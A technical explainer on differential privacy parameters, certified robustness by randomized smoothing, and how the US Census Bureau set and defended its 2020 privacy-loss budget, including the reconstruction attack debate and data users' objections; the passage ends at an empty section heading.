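# What differential privacy practice teaches about noise in language model safeguards

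## How noise protects: privacy-loss budgets and robustness certificates

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about people without exposing any one of them. An institution that follows it adds random noise of a known size to its figures before releasing them, so it can quantify how much the release could reveal about an individual. Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau had all adopted the standard by the time *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) reformulated its theory in terms of the bell curve.

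Some defenses for machine-learning models work in much the same way. An attacker can often make a classifier fail by changing its input slightly. The designer can weaken this attack by adding noise to many copies of the input, classifying each copy and taking a vote. The noise makes it possible to prove that no change to the input below a stated size will alter the outcome.

For both uses of noise, no theorem settles who should decide how much noise a safeguard carries, or how that person should explain the resulting guarantee to those who depend on it. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a paper about the 2020 US census, starts from the premise that policymakers must choose the parameters and therefore need explanations with as little technical content as possible, but it acknowledges that some parameters have no such explanation. Statistical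 agencies and technology companies have had to answer both questions publicly, before data users, reporters and judges. Designers of noise-based safeguards for language models now face the same questions with much less precedent to draw on.

### What differential privacy promises

An exact count can reveal information about one person. Suppose an agency publishes how many people in a database have green eyes, and an attacker already knows the eye color of everyone in it except one. A privacy specialist who blogs as Ted points out that the attacker can work out the last person's eye color by subtraction. If the published count is one higher than the number of green-eyed people the attacker knows about, the last person has green eyes. If the agency adds random noise to the count, the attacker can't be sure whether the difference comes from that person or from the noise.

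The formal definition compares two datasets, S and S′, that differ in one person's record. Let M be the randomized computation that produces the published output, and let E be any set of possible outputs. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every E,

P[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

The data are fixed, and all the probability comes from the noise. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called "pure" differential privacy, and ε alone limits how much one person's data can shift the odds of any output. If ε is small, any given output has nearly the same probability with or without that person's data.

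In *The privacy loss random variable*, Ted works through an example in which an agency publishes a noisy count of blue-eyed people. The true count is 1,000, and an attacker considers 1,000 and 1,001 equally likely. The agency adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. It sets the scale of the noise so that e^ε = 3, or ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. If the published figure is 999, the attacker's odds become 3 to 1 in favor of 1,000, because 999 is three times as likely under a true count of 1,000 as under 1,001. A published figure of 1,000.5 leaves the odds unchanged, and 1,003 misleads the attacker into favoring 1,001 by 3 to 1. No output can change the odds by more than a factor of three.

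Randomized response, a survey technique, reaches the same epsilon without a central agency. Each respondent answers truthfully half the time and otherwise gives a random yes or no. People whose true answer is yes report yes with probability 0.75, and those whose true answer is no report yes with probability 0.25. The ratio is 3, so ε is again ln 3, as Ted calculates. The surveyor can still estimate how many people's true answer is yes. If 400 of 1,000 answers are yes, about 500 of the answers are random, split evenly between yes and no. Subtracting 250 from each side leaves 150 yeses among 500 truthful answers, or 30%. The standard error of that estimate is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if everybody had told the truth.

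Epsilon can also be read as a limit on how well an attacker can test whether one person is in the data, and this is the reading that carries over to classifiers. Under pure differential privacy, a test with a false-alarm rate of α detects a person who is present with probability at most e^ε · α. At ε = ln 3 and a 5% false-alarm rate, that is at most 15%.

### Delta, mu, and what the numbers cover

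Analysts tend to prefer Gaussian noise, the ordinary bell curve, because it is familiar and rarely produces extreme values. Far out in the tails, however, the ratio between the two probabilities grows without limit, so no finite epsilon covers every output. Delta allows for the outputs that epsilon does not cover. In Ted's example, the agency adds Gaussian noise with variance 3 to the count of blue-eyed people. The output then breaks the threefold limit with a probability of about 0.054. Most of those breaches are slight, and weighting each by its severity gives a delta of 0.011. People often describe delta as "the chance that privacy fails", which is not quite right, and *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics* identifies it as a parameter that readers frequently misinterpret. In practice, institutions choose far smaller values. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine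 Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) describes two conventions, a delta below one divided by the number of records or one small enough for cryptography.

For Gaussian noise, Dong and colleagues replace the pair (ε, δ) with a single number, μ, which is the most that one person can change the released figure (the "sensitivity") divided by the standard deviation of the noise. One person changes a count by at most 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 2 gives μ = 0.5. Detecting one person in the data is then at least as hard as telling whether a single random draw came from a bell curve centered on 0 or one centered on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. With μ = 1 and a 5% false-alarm rate, an attacker detects someone who is in the data at most 26% of the time. Dong and colleagues call 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline, and 3 basically non-private, since at 3 an attacker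 can keep the rates of false alarms and misses both to about 7%.

Converting between ε and μ takes care. In *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Kulynych and Honkela (2026) calculate that μ = 1 corresponds to ε = 4.4 when δ is one in 100,000. For institutions used to pure ε, they recommend dividing that value by five to get μ, so an institution that would have accepted ε = 1 should ask for a μ of about 0.2.

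These figures mean little until the institution names the privacy unit, the thing whose change the noise is supposed to hide. *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of what experts want to see disclosed, lists the unit among nine categories of information that a stated guarantee needs. The choice of unit can matter more than everything else. Suppose a clinic protects single visits at μ = 0.5. Dong and colleagues prove that the guarantee for a group of k records is kμ, so a patient with ten visits is at μ = 5, well past the point they call non-private. The clinic's figure of 0.5 would mislead most patients even though it is true.

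Composition is the rule for adding up privacy losses when an institution publishes more than one figure. Pure epsilons add. Ted, in *The magic of Gaussian noise*, considers a table of how many patients saw each of 50 kinds of specialist. One patient might appear in all 50 counts, so a total epsilon of 1 leaves 0.02 for each, and the Laplace noise on every count has a standard deviation of about 71 instead of the 1.4 needed for a single count. Mus combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so their total grows more slowly. Publishing 50 counts instead of one multiplies the Gaussian noise by about 7, from a standard deviation of 3.7 to 26 (at ε = 1 and a delta of one in 100,000). Laplace noise is the better choice for one count, but Gaussian noise becomes better once a person can affect eight or more.

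A privacy-loss budget is the total privacy loss an institution permits across everything it releases from a dataset. Each extra table either uses up some of the budget or makes the other tables noisier.

### From a hidden record to a stable decision

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues at Columbia University proposed using the same inequality to protect a classifier in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error, such as a stop sign with a small sticker that a self-driving car reads as a yield sign. The paper treats the image as a database and its pixels as the rows. Differential privacy hides a small change in a database from anyone who looks at the output, so if the output is a classification, a small change to the pixels cannot affect it much. This protects the classification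 of the input, but not the privacy of the people in the training data, which is the usual purpose of differential privacy in machine learning.

The proof takes three steps. Let A be a classifier that adds noise internally and gives each label a score between 0 and 1. Suppose A is (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to any change of the input up to some size. Let x be the original input, x′ the attacked input, and E the average over the noise.

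1. The top label k can lose only so much: its average score after the attack is at least (E[A_k(x)] − δ) / e^ε.
2. A rival label i can gain only so much: its average score after the attack is at most e^ε · E[A_i(x)] + δ.
3. The top label therefore stays on top whenever the floor from step 1 is above the ceiling from step 2, which rearranges to E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) · E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε) · δ for every rival.

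An input that passes this check has a certificate, which is a proof that the decision will not change under a specified set of changes to the input. The certified radius is the size of the largest change the certificate covers. If the scores are 0.99 and 0.01 and delta is zero, the top score is 99 times the other, and the check succeeds for any epsilon up to about 2.3, which is half of ln 99. Delta plays a different role here than in privacy. A nonzero delta makes the check harder to pass, but it adds no chance that the certificate will fail.

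The following year, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its present name and a much better bound. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs an ordinary classifier on many such noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. Text needs other kinds of randomness because Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words. Cohen and colleagues derived their bound without differential privacy. They considered all classifiers that return a given answer on a fraction p of the noisy copies, and asked for which one that fraction would fall the most if an attacker shifted the input by a distance r.

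The worst case turns out to be a very simple classifier, one that splits the space of inputs with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift. Only the noise along the direction of the shift then matters, and the problem shrinks to one dimension. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard bell-curve draw falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse lookup. Before the attack, the boundary sits Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the input. The attack brings it closer by r/σ standard deviations. So a decision with probability p keeps a probability of at least

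Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

If p = 0.99 and r = σ = 1, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and Φ(2.33 − 1) is about 0.91. An attacker who moves the input by one standard deviation of the noise can therefore lower the vote from 99% to no less than about 91%. With two possible answers, the result changes only if the vote falls below one half, which cannot happen until r reaches σ · Φ⁻¹(p), so the certified radius for this input is about 2.33.

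The noisy input is a Gaussian release in which the "one person's effect" is an edit of size r, so its μ, as Dong and colleagues define it, is r/σ. The classifier cannot weaken this guarantee, because no computation on a differentially private output can make that output more revealing. The guarantee also limits how much the edit can change the probability of any event. If an event has probability α under one input, it has probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + μ) under the other. For example, if the classifier has a 0.01 probability of changing its usual answer on the original input, then with μ = 1 the edit can raise that probability to at most Φ(−2.33 + 1), or about 0.09, and the usual answer keeps a probability of at least about 0.91.

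| | Published statistic | Smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What the noise hides | One person's record | An edit to the input |
| Size of the effect | Sensitivity of the figure | r |
| Noise scale | σ | σ |
| Mu | Sensitivity / σ | r/σ |
| What composes | Several releases from one dataset | Several noisy looks at one input |

Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) proved in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* that this route gives exactly the radius that Cohen and colleagues had found without differential privacy. The 2018 certificates were weaker because of their (ε, δ) accounting. For the same decision (0.99 against 0.01) and the same noise, the 2018 formula gives a certified radius of about 0.55 instead of 2.33.

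Restoring the link was useful because it made composition possible. A defense that processes the input twice, adding noise with σ = 2 each time, has the same guarantee as one that processes it once with σ of about 1.4, even if the second step depends on the result of the first. Lyu and colleagues use this to find the relevant part of an image and then classify it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies the same accounting to a model that removes noise from an image over many steps.

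The two fields do part ways over how large a mu is tolerable. For a decision that starts at 0.99, the floor after the attack is:

| μ = r/σ | Lowest possible probability | Verdict of Dong and colleagues for privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | Reasonably private |
| 1 | 0.91 | Borderline |
| 2 | 0.63 | – |
| 3 | 0.25 | Basically non-private |

A classifier's majority vote survives μ = 2 with some room to spare, while a privacy officer would probably already be worried at μ = 1. The tolerances differ because any shift in the odds, however small, helps someone trying to infer private data, but an attacker on a classifier gains nothing until the vote crosses one half.

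### Epsilon near 17

Pure epsilon also gives a floor. A decision with probability p keeps a probability of at least the larger of e^(−ε) · p and 1 − e^ε · (1 − p). At ε = 1 and p = 0.99, the floor is 0.97, which is high enough to be useful. At ε = 17, e^ε is about 24 million, and the floor drops to 0.00000004. Under the same bound, an attacker who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate could succeed in the detection test more than 99.99999% of the time. A certificate from the three-step proof would require the top label to outscore its rivals by a factor of roughly 580 trillion. Epsilons this large are used in practice. In 2021 the US Census Bureau reported an overall epsilon of 19.61 for the redistricting data from its 2020 census, of which 17.14 was for person records.

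A safeguard with such an epsilon can still offer protection. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, trace the problem to a reporting habit. An institution adds Gaussian noise, which has its own guarantee, and then converts that guarantee into a single epsilon at some tiny delta, losing most of the information. By the tables of Kulynych and Honkela, a Gaussian guarantee of μ = 2 becomes ε = 10 at a delta of one in 100,000, and ε = 13 at one in 100 million. Read as a pure epsilon, either number leaves the 0.99 decision with practically no floor, whereas the Gaussian formula gives a floor of 0.63. The reported epsilon also depends on the delta the institution chooses, and Terada and colleagues warn that readers who look only at epsilon may mistake the effect of that choice for a difference in protection.

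Gomez and colleagues found the same gap in an image classifier trained with noise to protect its training data. The full analysis shows that, at a 10% false-alarm rate, an attacker can detect at most 61% of the people in the training set. The single (ε, δ) pair that developers would normally publish gives a limit of 99.95%. Gomez and colleagues want developers to report mu instead. That seems right for Gaussian noise, although mu is less familiar and fits some other kinds of noise poorly.

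### What the noise costs

More noise gives a stronger guarantee but a less useful output. Cohen and colleagues measured this tradeoff on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In the table, "certified" means that the classifier was right and had a certificate for at least the given radius.

| Noise σ | Accuracy with no attack | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1 | Certified at radius 3 |
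|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 12% |

The safest noise level depends on the size of the attack. Against attacks of size 0.5, the lightest noise does best, because heavier noise obscures the picture and leaves fewer correct answers to certify. A designer therefore has to decide which attacks matter before choosing σ. The radii are small in everyday terms. At a radius of 1, an attacker can change a single pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness steps out of 255.

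Certification also takes computing time. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the defense estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and certifies only what the sample supports. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds and left at most a 0.1% chance that a given certificate was wrong. Even when every copy agrees, a sample of that size supports a radius of only about four times σ. Predicting a label without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close.

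Lowering epsilon strengthens the privacy of a published count but makes the count less accurate. Halving epsilon from 1 to 0.5 doubles the standard deviation of the Laplace noise, from 1.4 to 2.8. No one would notice that much noise in a city's population, but on a block with three residents it is about as large as the count.

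## How the Census Bureau set its budget for the 2020 redistricting data

The US Census Bureau had to balance privacy against accuracy for nearly six million blocks when it prepared the 2020 redistricting data, the tables of race, ethnicity and voting age that states use to draw legislative districts. Noise that hides one resident of a small block can also distort the counts for the block's voting district.

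### The duty of confidentiality

Title 13 of the US Code, enacted in 1954, forbids the Bureau from publishing anything that could let a reader identify the data supplied by a particular person or business. The law sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. The scientific advisory group JASON, in *Consistency of Data Products and Formal Privacy Methods for the 2020 Census* (2022), found the current reading of the rule incompatible with what researchers now understand about privacy.

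From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau relied mainly on record swapping. It exchanged the records of a small fraction of households with those of similar households nearby and then tabulated the altered file. It kept the details secret because publishing them would have weakened the privacy protection. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) points out that the secrecy also kept researchers from measuring the error that swapping added, so they usually ignored it.

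The Bureau protected individual records more strictly than tables. For the 2010 census, it released records for only a 10% sample of people, and never for an area with fewer than 100,000 residents. But it published tables for single blocks, some of which had one resident. This difference made sense only if nobody could reconstruct the records from the tables.

### The reconstruction experiment

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested whether an attacker could reconstruct residents' records from the published tables. They treated every count in 34 of the tables as an equation about the unknown residents. For example, one table lists a single resident, who is White, on a block in Yankton, South Dakota. A second shows a White man aged 25 to 29 on the block, and a third shows no Hispanic residents. Together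 they give the man's whole record, which no single table contained. For larger blocks, optimization software finds a set of residents that satisfies all the equations.

For 70% of populated blocks, home to 97 million people, all reconstructions that fit the published tables contain the same records, provided that most adult ages are grouped into narrow ranges. Across the whole country, two reconstructions can disagree on at most about a fifth of records. The Bureau's team calculated these limits block by block in response to *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022), which argued that the number of possible reconstructions is practically infinite and that each would attach different identities to the records. Because an attacker could run the same check without any confidential data, this objection fails for those 97 million people.

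The reconstructed records have no names, so an attacker has to match them by block, sex and age to a list with names to learn each person's race and ethnicity. The Bureau tried this with commercial marketing data and, as a worst case, with the identities in the census itself. In the results it first made public, 46.48% of reconstructed records exactly matched a real one, and the commercial data led to confirmed identifications of 16.85% of the population. The worst-case test identified 58%, or roughly 180 million people, according to the blog post *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021). John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

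### How much of the match was chance

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected that the Bureau had never compared these rates with random guessing. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people whose ages and sexes they drew at random from the 2010 population. A random combination of age and sex matched somebody on the block 52.6% of the time. Giving everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity is right for 77.8% of people, so guessing alone should match about 40.9% of people on all four characteristics, which is not much below the Bureau's 46.48%. They also noticed that the match rate rose with block size, as chance matches would, although reconstruction should work best on small blocks.

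The Bureau moved half of all households to a different block and ran its attack again, and the match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%. The Bureau concluded that even extreme swapping does not protect people. Ruggles and Van Riper thought it more plausible that most of the matches had been due to chance, so moving households hardly changed the rate.

In court, the Bureau replied that the danger was in blocks with fewer than ten people. It matched just over 20% of records in those blocks, while the simulation guessed even age and sex correctly only 2.6% of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper attributed the 20% to the tables giving ages in five-year groups, since a random pick within the right group is correct one time in five. That explains the match rate well, but it also means the published table narrowed a person's age to five years on a block where blind guessing rarely succeeds.

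Abowd and colleagues replied more fully in their 2023 paper. They accept that the national rates look no better than guessing. With the commercial data, 41.2% of the attack's inferences were right, while always guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity would have been right 45.9% of the time. They argue that the national rate measures the wrong thing, because confidentiality concerns only what an attacker learns from a person's own answers. In a county that is 96.7% White, guessing that a resident is White will usually be right even if she never returned her form. But in a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, the tables would suggest that everyone is White if the Asian resident's record were left out, so a correct inference about that person can come only from their own census response.

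The team therefore looked at people who were alone in their sex and age group on their block and whose race or ethnicity differed from the block's most common one. Guessing the most common group would be wrong for all of these people. On blocks with only one possible reconstruction, an attacker could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy.

This answers the objection about chance, but only for a much smaller claim than the original. The 3.4 million people are about 1% of the population, and the attacker must already know each target's address, sex and age. Ruggles and Van Riper add that census answers are not very sensitive and are often available from voter rolls or property records. Abowd and colleagues respond that the same method could expose a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or a household that exceeds its lease's occupancy limit, although they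 did not test this. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of disclosure control in the census, reports no documented case of an outsider revealing an identified person's answers. The experiment shows that the 2010 tables leaked information, but it does not establish how much noise would have stopped the leak.

### The TopDown Algorithm

The Bureau replaced swapping with the TopDown Algorithm, whose noise settings it could publish without weakening the protection. The privacy unit is one person's record, or one housing unit's record for the housing tables.

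1. It sorts the residents of each area into 2,016 types, using eight kinds of living quarters, two age groups (under 18, and 18 or over), Hispanic or non-Hispanic ethnicity, and 63 combinations of races.
2. It takes up to 11 sets of counts for each area, from the total population to the number of people of every type, and adds random noise to each count. It does this separately for the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks. The noise follows a whole-number version of the bell curve.
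3. Starting with the nation, it looks for the table that comes closest to the noisy counts without any negative entries. The more precise counts get more weight. It then rounds the entries to whole people.
4. It freezes the national table and repeats the search for the states, which must add up to the nation. Counties, tracts, block groups and blocks follow in the same way.
5. It writes one artificial record for each person in the finished table, and the Bureau's ordinary software tabulates those records for publication.

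Working from the top down keeps errors from accumulating. JASON explains that if the Bureau had added noise only to block counts and then summed them, a county's total would have included the combined error of all its blocks.

The Bureau adds no noise to some figures, called invariants: the total population of each state, the number of housing units on each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters (prisons, dormitories, nursing homes) on each block. The Constitution requires a count for dividing seats in the House of Representatives, and in 2020 Minnesota won the last seat over New York by a margin of 26 people. The Bureau already shares the housing counts with local governments that help correct its address list. Mathematically, an invariant amounts to an infinite privacy loss. The Bureau leaves invariants out of its accounting, so its published epsilon describes only the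 protection of everything else.

Steps 3 to 5 use the noisy counts and the invariants but no other confidential data, so they use no more of the privacy budget. They do introduce bias, because noise can push a small count below zero and the algorithm then has to raise it. In a run on 2010 data with the final settings, blocks that could have had residents but had none were given 2.7 people on average, and the most populous blocks tended to lose a few. Abowd and colleagues attribute this to the requirement for whole, non-negative records rather than to the privacy noise.

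### From epsilon 6 to 19.61

The Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee chose the budget. It started from the assumption, recorded in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019), that the Bureau should use the lowest epsilon that would still meet users' legitimate needs. The committee first tried its choices on demonstration data, which let users compare protected 2010 figures with those already published.

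| Version | Persons | Housing | Total epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 demonstration | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| September and November 2020 demonstrations | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| April 2021 demonstration | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| June 2021, final | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

An even earlier test in Providence, Rhode Island, had used a budget of 0.25, which left the data too inaccurate to be useful. Abowd and colleagues give a total budget of 6 for the May 2020 demonstration, but JASON gives 4.5.

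The rows do not form a single scale. In 2019 the budget also covered tables outside the redistricting data, and epsilon was pure. In September 2020 the Bureau switched to Gaussian noise, which gave more accurate results for a comparable budget, and began to account for privacy loss with a parameter called rho. For Gaussian noise, rho is half the square of mu, and the rhos of separate releases simply add. At the Bureau's usual delta of one in ten billion, rho converts to epsilon as

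ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

The final budget was ρ = 2.63, with 2.56 for persons and 0.07 for housing. Converting the total with the formula gives an epsilon of about 18.2. The official epsilon of 19.61 is higher because the Bureau converted the two parts separately and added the results. It did this to keep the figure comparable with earlier announcements.

The big increase in April 2021 came from a target for redistricting. In places and other areas with at least 500 residents, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population had to stay within 5 percentage points of its enumerated share at least 95% of the time. The Bureau developed this target with data users so that the figures would be reliable enough for enforcing the Voting Rights Act, which forbids drawing districts that dilute minority votes. The Justice Department supplied 73 redistricting cases as examples, many of them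 involving small populations.

Staff then searched for the smallest budget that met the target. They began with the nation and found the lowest rho that met the target with no noise at any other level. They then added noise to the lower levels one at a time, and whenever the results missed the target, they raised the budgets of the levels already set. The search took about five months because every run had to continue down to the blocks. Staff used 2010 data throughout, since tuning on the 2020 records would have leaked information about them. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* reports more than 600 test runs. These runs led to a rho of 1.095, which the Bureau announced as an epsilon of 10.3 for persons and 1.9 for housing.

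Those settings already met the redistricting target. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021), the committee still raised the budget to its final level of 19.61 because data users wanted better figures for towns, tracts, race and ethnicity, and housing occupancy. It refused requests for nearly perfect block counts, which would have left no effective privacy protection. With the final settings, the algorithm met the original target even in places with 200 to 249 residents.

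The committee decided how accurate the data had to be and accepted the smallest epsilon that achieved that accuracy. It had no corresponding limit on how often an attack might succeed. JASON found that the Bureau had not measured concrete disclosure risks well enough to use them in the decision.

### Where the budget went

The total conceals a large shift between geographic levels. The table shows each level's share of the rho for person records.

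| Level | April 2021 | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 5% | 3% |
| State | 15% | 35% |
| County | 8% | 11% |
| Tract | 5% | 17% |
| Block group | 17% | 31% |
| Block | 51% | 4% |

Nearly all of the state share went to dividing each state's population between its American Indian and Alaska Native areas and the rest of the state. This split alone took about 32% of the budget for persons. State population totals are invariant, so they used none of the budget. The American Indian and Alaska Native areas often cross county lines, and their figures would have been inaccurate without a separate branch in the geographic hierarchy.

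The Bureau allocated about 60% of the persons budget to total population counts, about 16% to counts of race by Hispanic origin, and 21% to the full breakdown into 2,016 types of person. JASON objected to the last allocation because the Bureau never publishes those counts and needs them mainly to generate artificial records.

These shares determine how much noise is added to each figure. County totals received 76% of the county level's 11%, or a rho of about 0.21. Moving one person can change two counties' totals by one each, so the standard deviation of the noise is 1/√ρ, or about 2.2 people. Bell-curve noise of that size produces an average error of 1.7 people, and in the Bureau's run on 2010 data the average county error was 1.75. Block totals received so little of the budget that the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 89 people. The published block totals were off by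 only 4.85 people on average, because the algorithm also uses the block's detailed counts and the more accurately measured block group that contains it.

After the shift, the final data protected a person's exact location better than the April data did, even though the overall guarantee was much weaker. The total rho more than doubled, but the block level's share of it fell from 0.53 to 0.10. If a person moved to another block within the same block group (the Bureau drew special block groups for the algorithm), only the block-level counts would change. By the conversion formula, the epsilon for such a move was about 7.5 under the April settings and about 3.2 under the final ones.

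### Too high to protect anyone?

Most data users thought the Bureau was adding too much noise, but JASON was concerned that the final budget guaranteed almost no privacy. It calculated the upper limit on how often an attacker with a 1% false-alarm rate could tell one version of a person's record from another. At an epsilon of 0.25, the limit is 1.3%, barely better than guessing. It rises to 90% at 4.5 and to practically 100% at 19.61, the final budget. JASON concluded that a guarantee at this level does little to ensure that an attacker stays uncertain.

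Part of that result comes from the conversion to epsilon. JASON lowered the limit on the chance of detection to 99.7% by trying other pairs of epsilon and delta for the same rho. Restating the budget as a mu of about 2.3 lowers the limit to roughly 50%, which is still weak protection by the usual standards of differential privacy, but far from none.

In the Bureau's algorithm paper, Abowd and colleagues also warn that a single pair of epsilon and delta gives a very incomplete picture of the protection. When the Bureau announced the April budget, it argued that the way it divided the epsilon of 10.3 gave some protection to every record and every published characteristic. In June, its acting director, Ron Jarmin, defended the final settings as the best balance between usable statistics and the legal duty of confidentiality.

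Experiments also provided some support. When the Bureau ran its reconstruction attack on data protected at an epsilon of 16, it reidentified 8.2% of people, compared with 17% without noise. JASON cautions that this attacker did not try to correct for the noise, so one that did might reidentify more people. Chance matches presumably inflate both rates, as Ruggles and Van Riper showed for the original experiment. In the reconstruction study, Abowd and colleagues compared the 2020 system with stronger swapping and with suppressing small counts. They found that only the 2020 system defeated their attack and kept the data accurate enough for redistricting. That is a good reason to prefer it to the alternatives, but the result applies only to the attacks the Bureau tried, and a formal guarantee is appealing because it also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

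### The later 2020 products

The Bureau called 19.61 its "global" budget, which JASON considered misleading because the figure covered only the redistricting data. The Bureau later published several more sets of tables from the same census, on age, households and detailed ethnic and tribal groups, and each set had its own budget.

One of these budgets was much larger than the redistricting budget. The Bureau initially calculated a rho of 19.776 for the first file on detailed ethnic and tribal groups, released in September 2023. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Papers, Code, and Findings for 2020 Census Data Products* (2024) halves that to 9.888, because a new proof showed that the noise already in the published data gave a stronger guarantee than the Bureau had thought.

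The total for the whole census is the sum of the rhos of all the products. The Bureau explained this in its 2024 notice but did not give the sum. A figure near 40 is sometimes used as the total, but it does not appear in the notice. That figure is too low to be the total epsilon, because the redistricting data and the detailed file alone have a combined rho of about 12.5, which converts to an epsilon of about 46. Whether it is the total rho remains unconfirmed.

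## What census data users objected to and how the Bureau answered

Abowd and Hawes (2023), in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, count more than 1,200 public comments on the Bureau's new privacy system submitted between July 2018 and August 2021. Users who tried the demonstration data complained of unequal voting districts, distorted disease rates, and blocks that had residents but no housing.

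Such errors could come from the noise or from post-processing, which converts the noisy counts to whole numbers and makes the tables consistent. A larger privacy budget reduces the noise but may not remove bias added by post-processing.

### Voting districts

In *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) tested the April 2021 demonstration data as a map drawer would use them. They treated the protected counts as exact, used software to draw thousands of realistic district maps, and then measured those maps with the original 2010 counts.

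The population of an average precinct was off by about 1%, or 18 people. Counts tended to be too low in racially mixed precincts and too high in those dominated by one group. Across 70 congressional districts the average change was 308 people, but in two districts in and around Philadelphia it was about 2,150.

Congressional districts within a state must have nearly equal populations. Of 10,000 Pennsylvania maps that appeared equal to within 0.1% in the protected data, 9,915 broke that limit in the original counts. (In a Pennsylvania district, 0.1% is about 700 people.)

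In smaller districts, the protected data could also hide majorities of Black and Hispanic voters. A court had found that school board elections in East Ramapo, New York, violated the Voting Rights Act. The researchers estimated each voter's race from name, address and census data, and drew 10,000 maps for the nine-member board. They counted the districts in which most registered voters were Black or Hispanic. With the original data, 6,774 maps had two such districts. With the protected data, 56% of those maps seemed to have only one, and no map seemed to have more than it did with the original data.

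Kenny and colleagues blamed post-processing for the bias against mixed precincts, and suspected that the Bureau's accuracy target made it worse by favoring the largest group in each area. When they repeated the work with the final settings in August 2021, the largest error for an existing congressional district had fallen from 2,164 people to 319, but the precinct bias had only halved. Maps drawn to meet strict population limits still often violated them, and in some districts the measured partisan or racial tilt was still off by several percentage points. They doubted that any increase in the privacy budget would remove the remaining bias, because the algorithm controls errors for tracts and larger areas, and precincts cut across tract lines.

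*Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2023), a later evaluation with better data, found that precincts and similar areas that are 30% to 70% non-White lose one to three people from their counts on average. The Bureau had largely resolved the complaint about congressional districts, but small errors in race data can still matter in a school board election, where a district may contain a few thousand voters.

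### Disease rates and rural counties

A disease or death rate is the number of cases or deaths divided by the population, so an error in the count of a small population distorts the rate. If a county has 5 deaths in a group of 100 people and the census reports the group as 80, the calculated death rate is a quarter too high.

The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) describes tests of this problem on the March 2022 demonstration data, which covered age and households in more detail. An analyst named Werner calculated health statistics from both the protected 2010 data and the original publication. County death rates from heart disease were reasonably close. Rates for separate age and sex groups often differed substantially in populations under 10,000, and so did COVID-19 rates for groups other than White people, particularly outside metropolitan areas. Asthma rates matched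 well for counties but much less well for tracts.

Health officials repeated the tests on the next version, in August 2022, and found only "minimal improvements". The Bureau then changed the settings again before the final release. The National Academies report that this change made counts of children by single year of age more accurate in counties but made counts by five-year age group less accurate. Since analysts often calculate death rates for five-year groups, the change may have made those rates less accurate.

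Mueller, a rural demographer, compared the two versions for the most rural counties. In a large share of them, the Black, Hispanic, or American Indian and Alaska Native population differed by 10% or more. Those totals came from the redistricting system, whose settings were already final, so the differences remained in the published census. Mueller argued that small groups and places "have just as much of a right to accuracy".

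Noise probably explains most of these differences, because it distorts small counts the most. But neither analyst could separate noise from post-processing, and both used a benchmark that the Bureau had already altered by swapping. If two versions of a figure have independent errors of equal size, the gap between them is typically 1.4 times either error. Comparisons with the 2010 tables therefore exaggerated the new system's errors in race and age.

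### Towns and reservations

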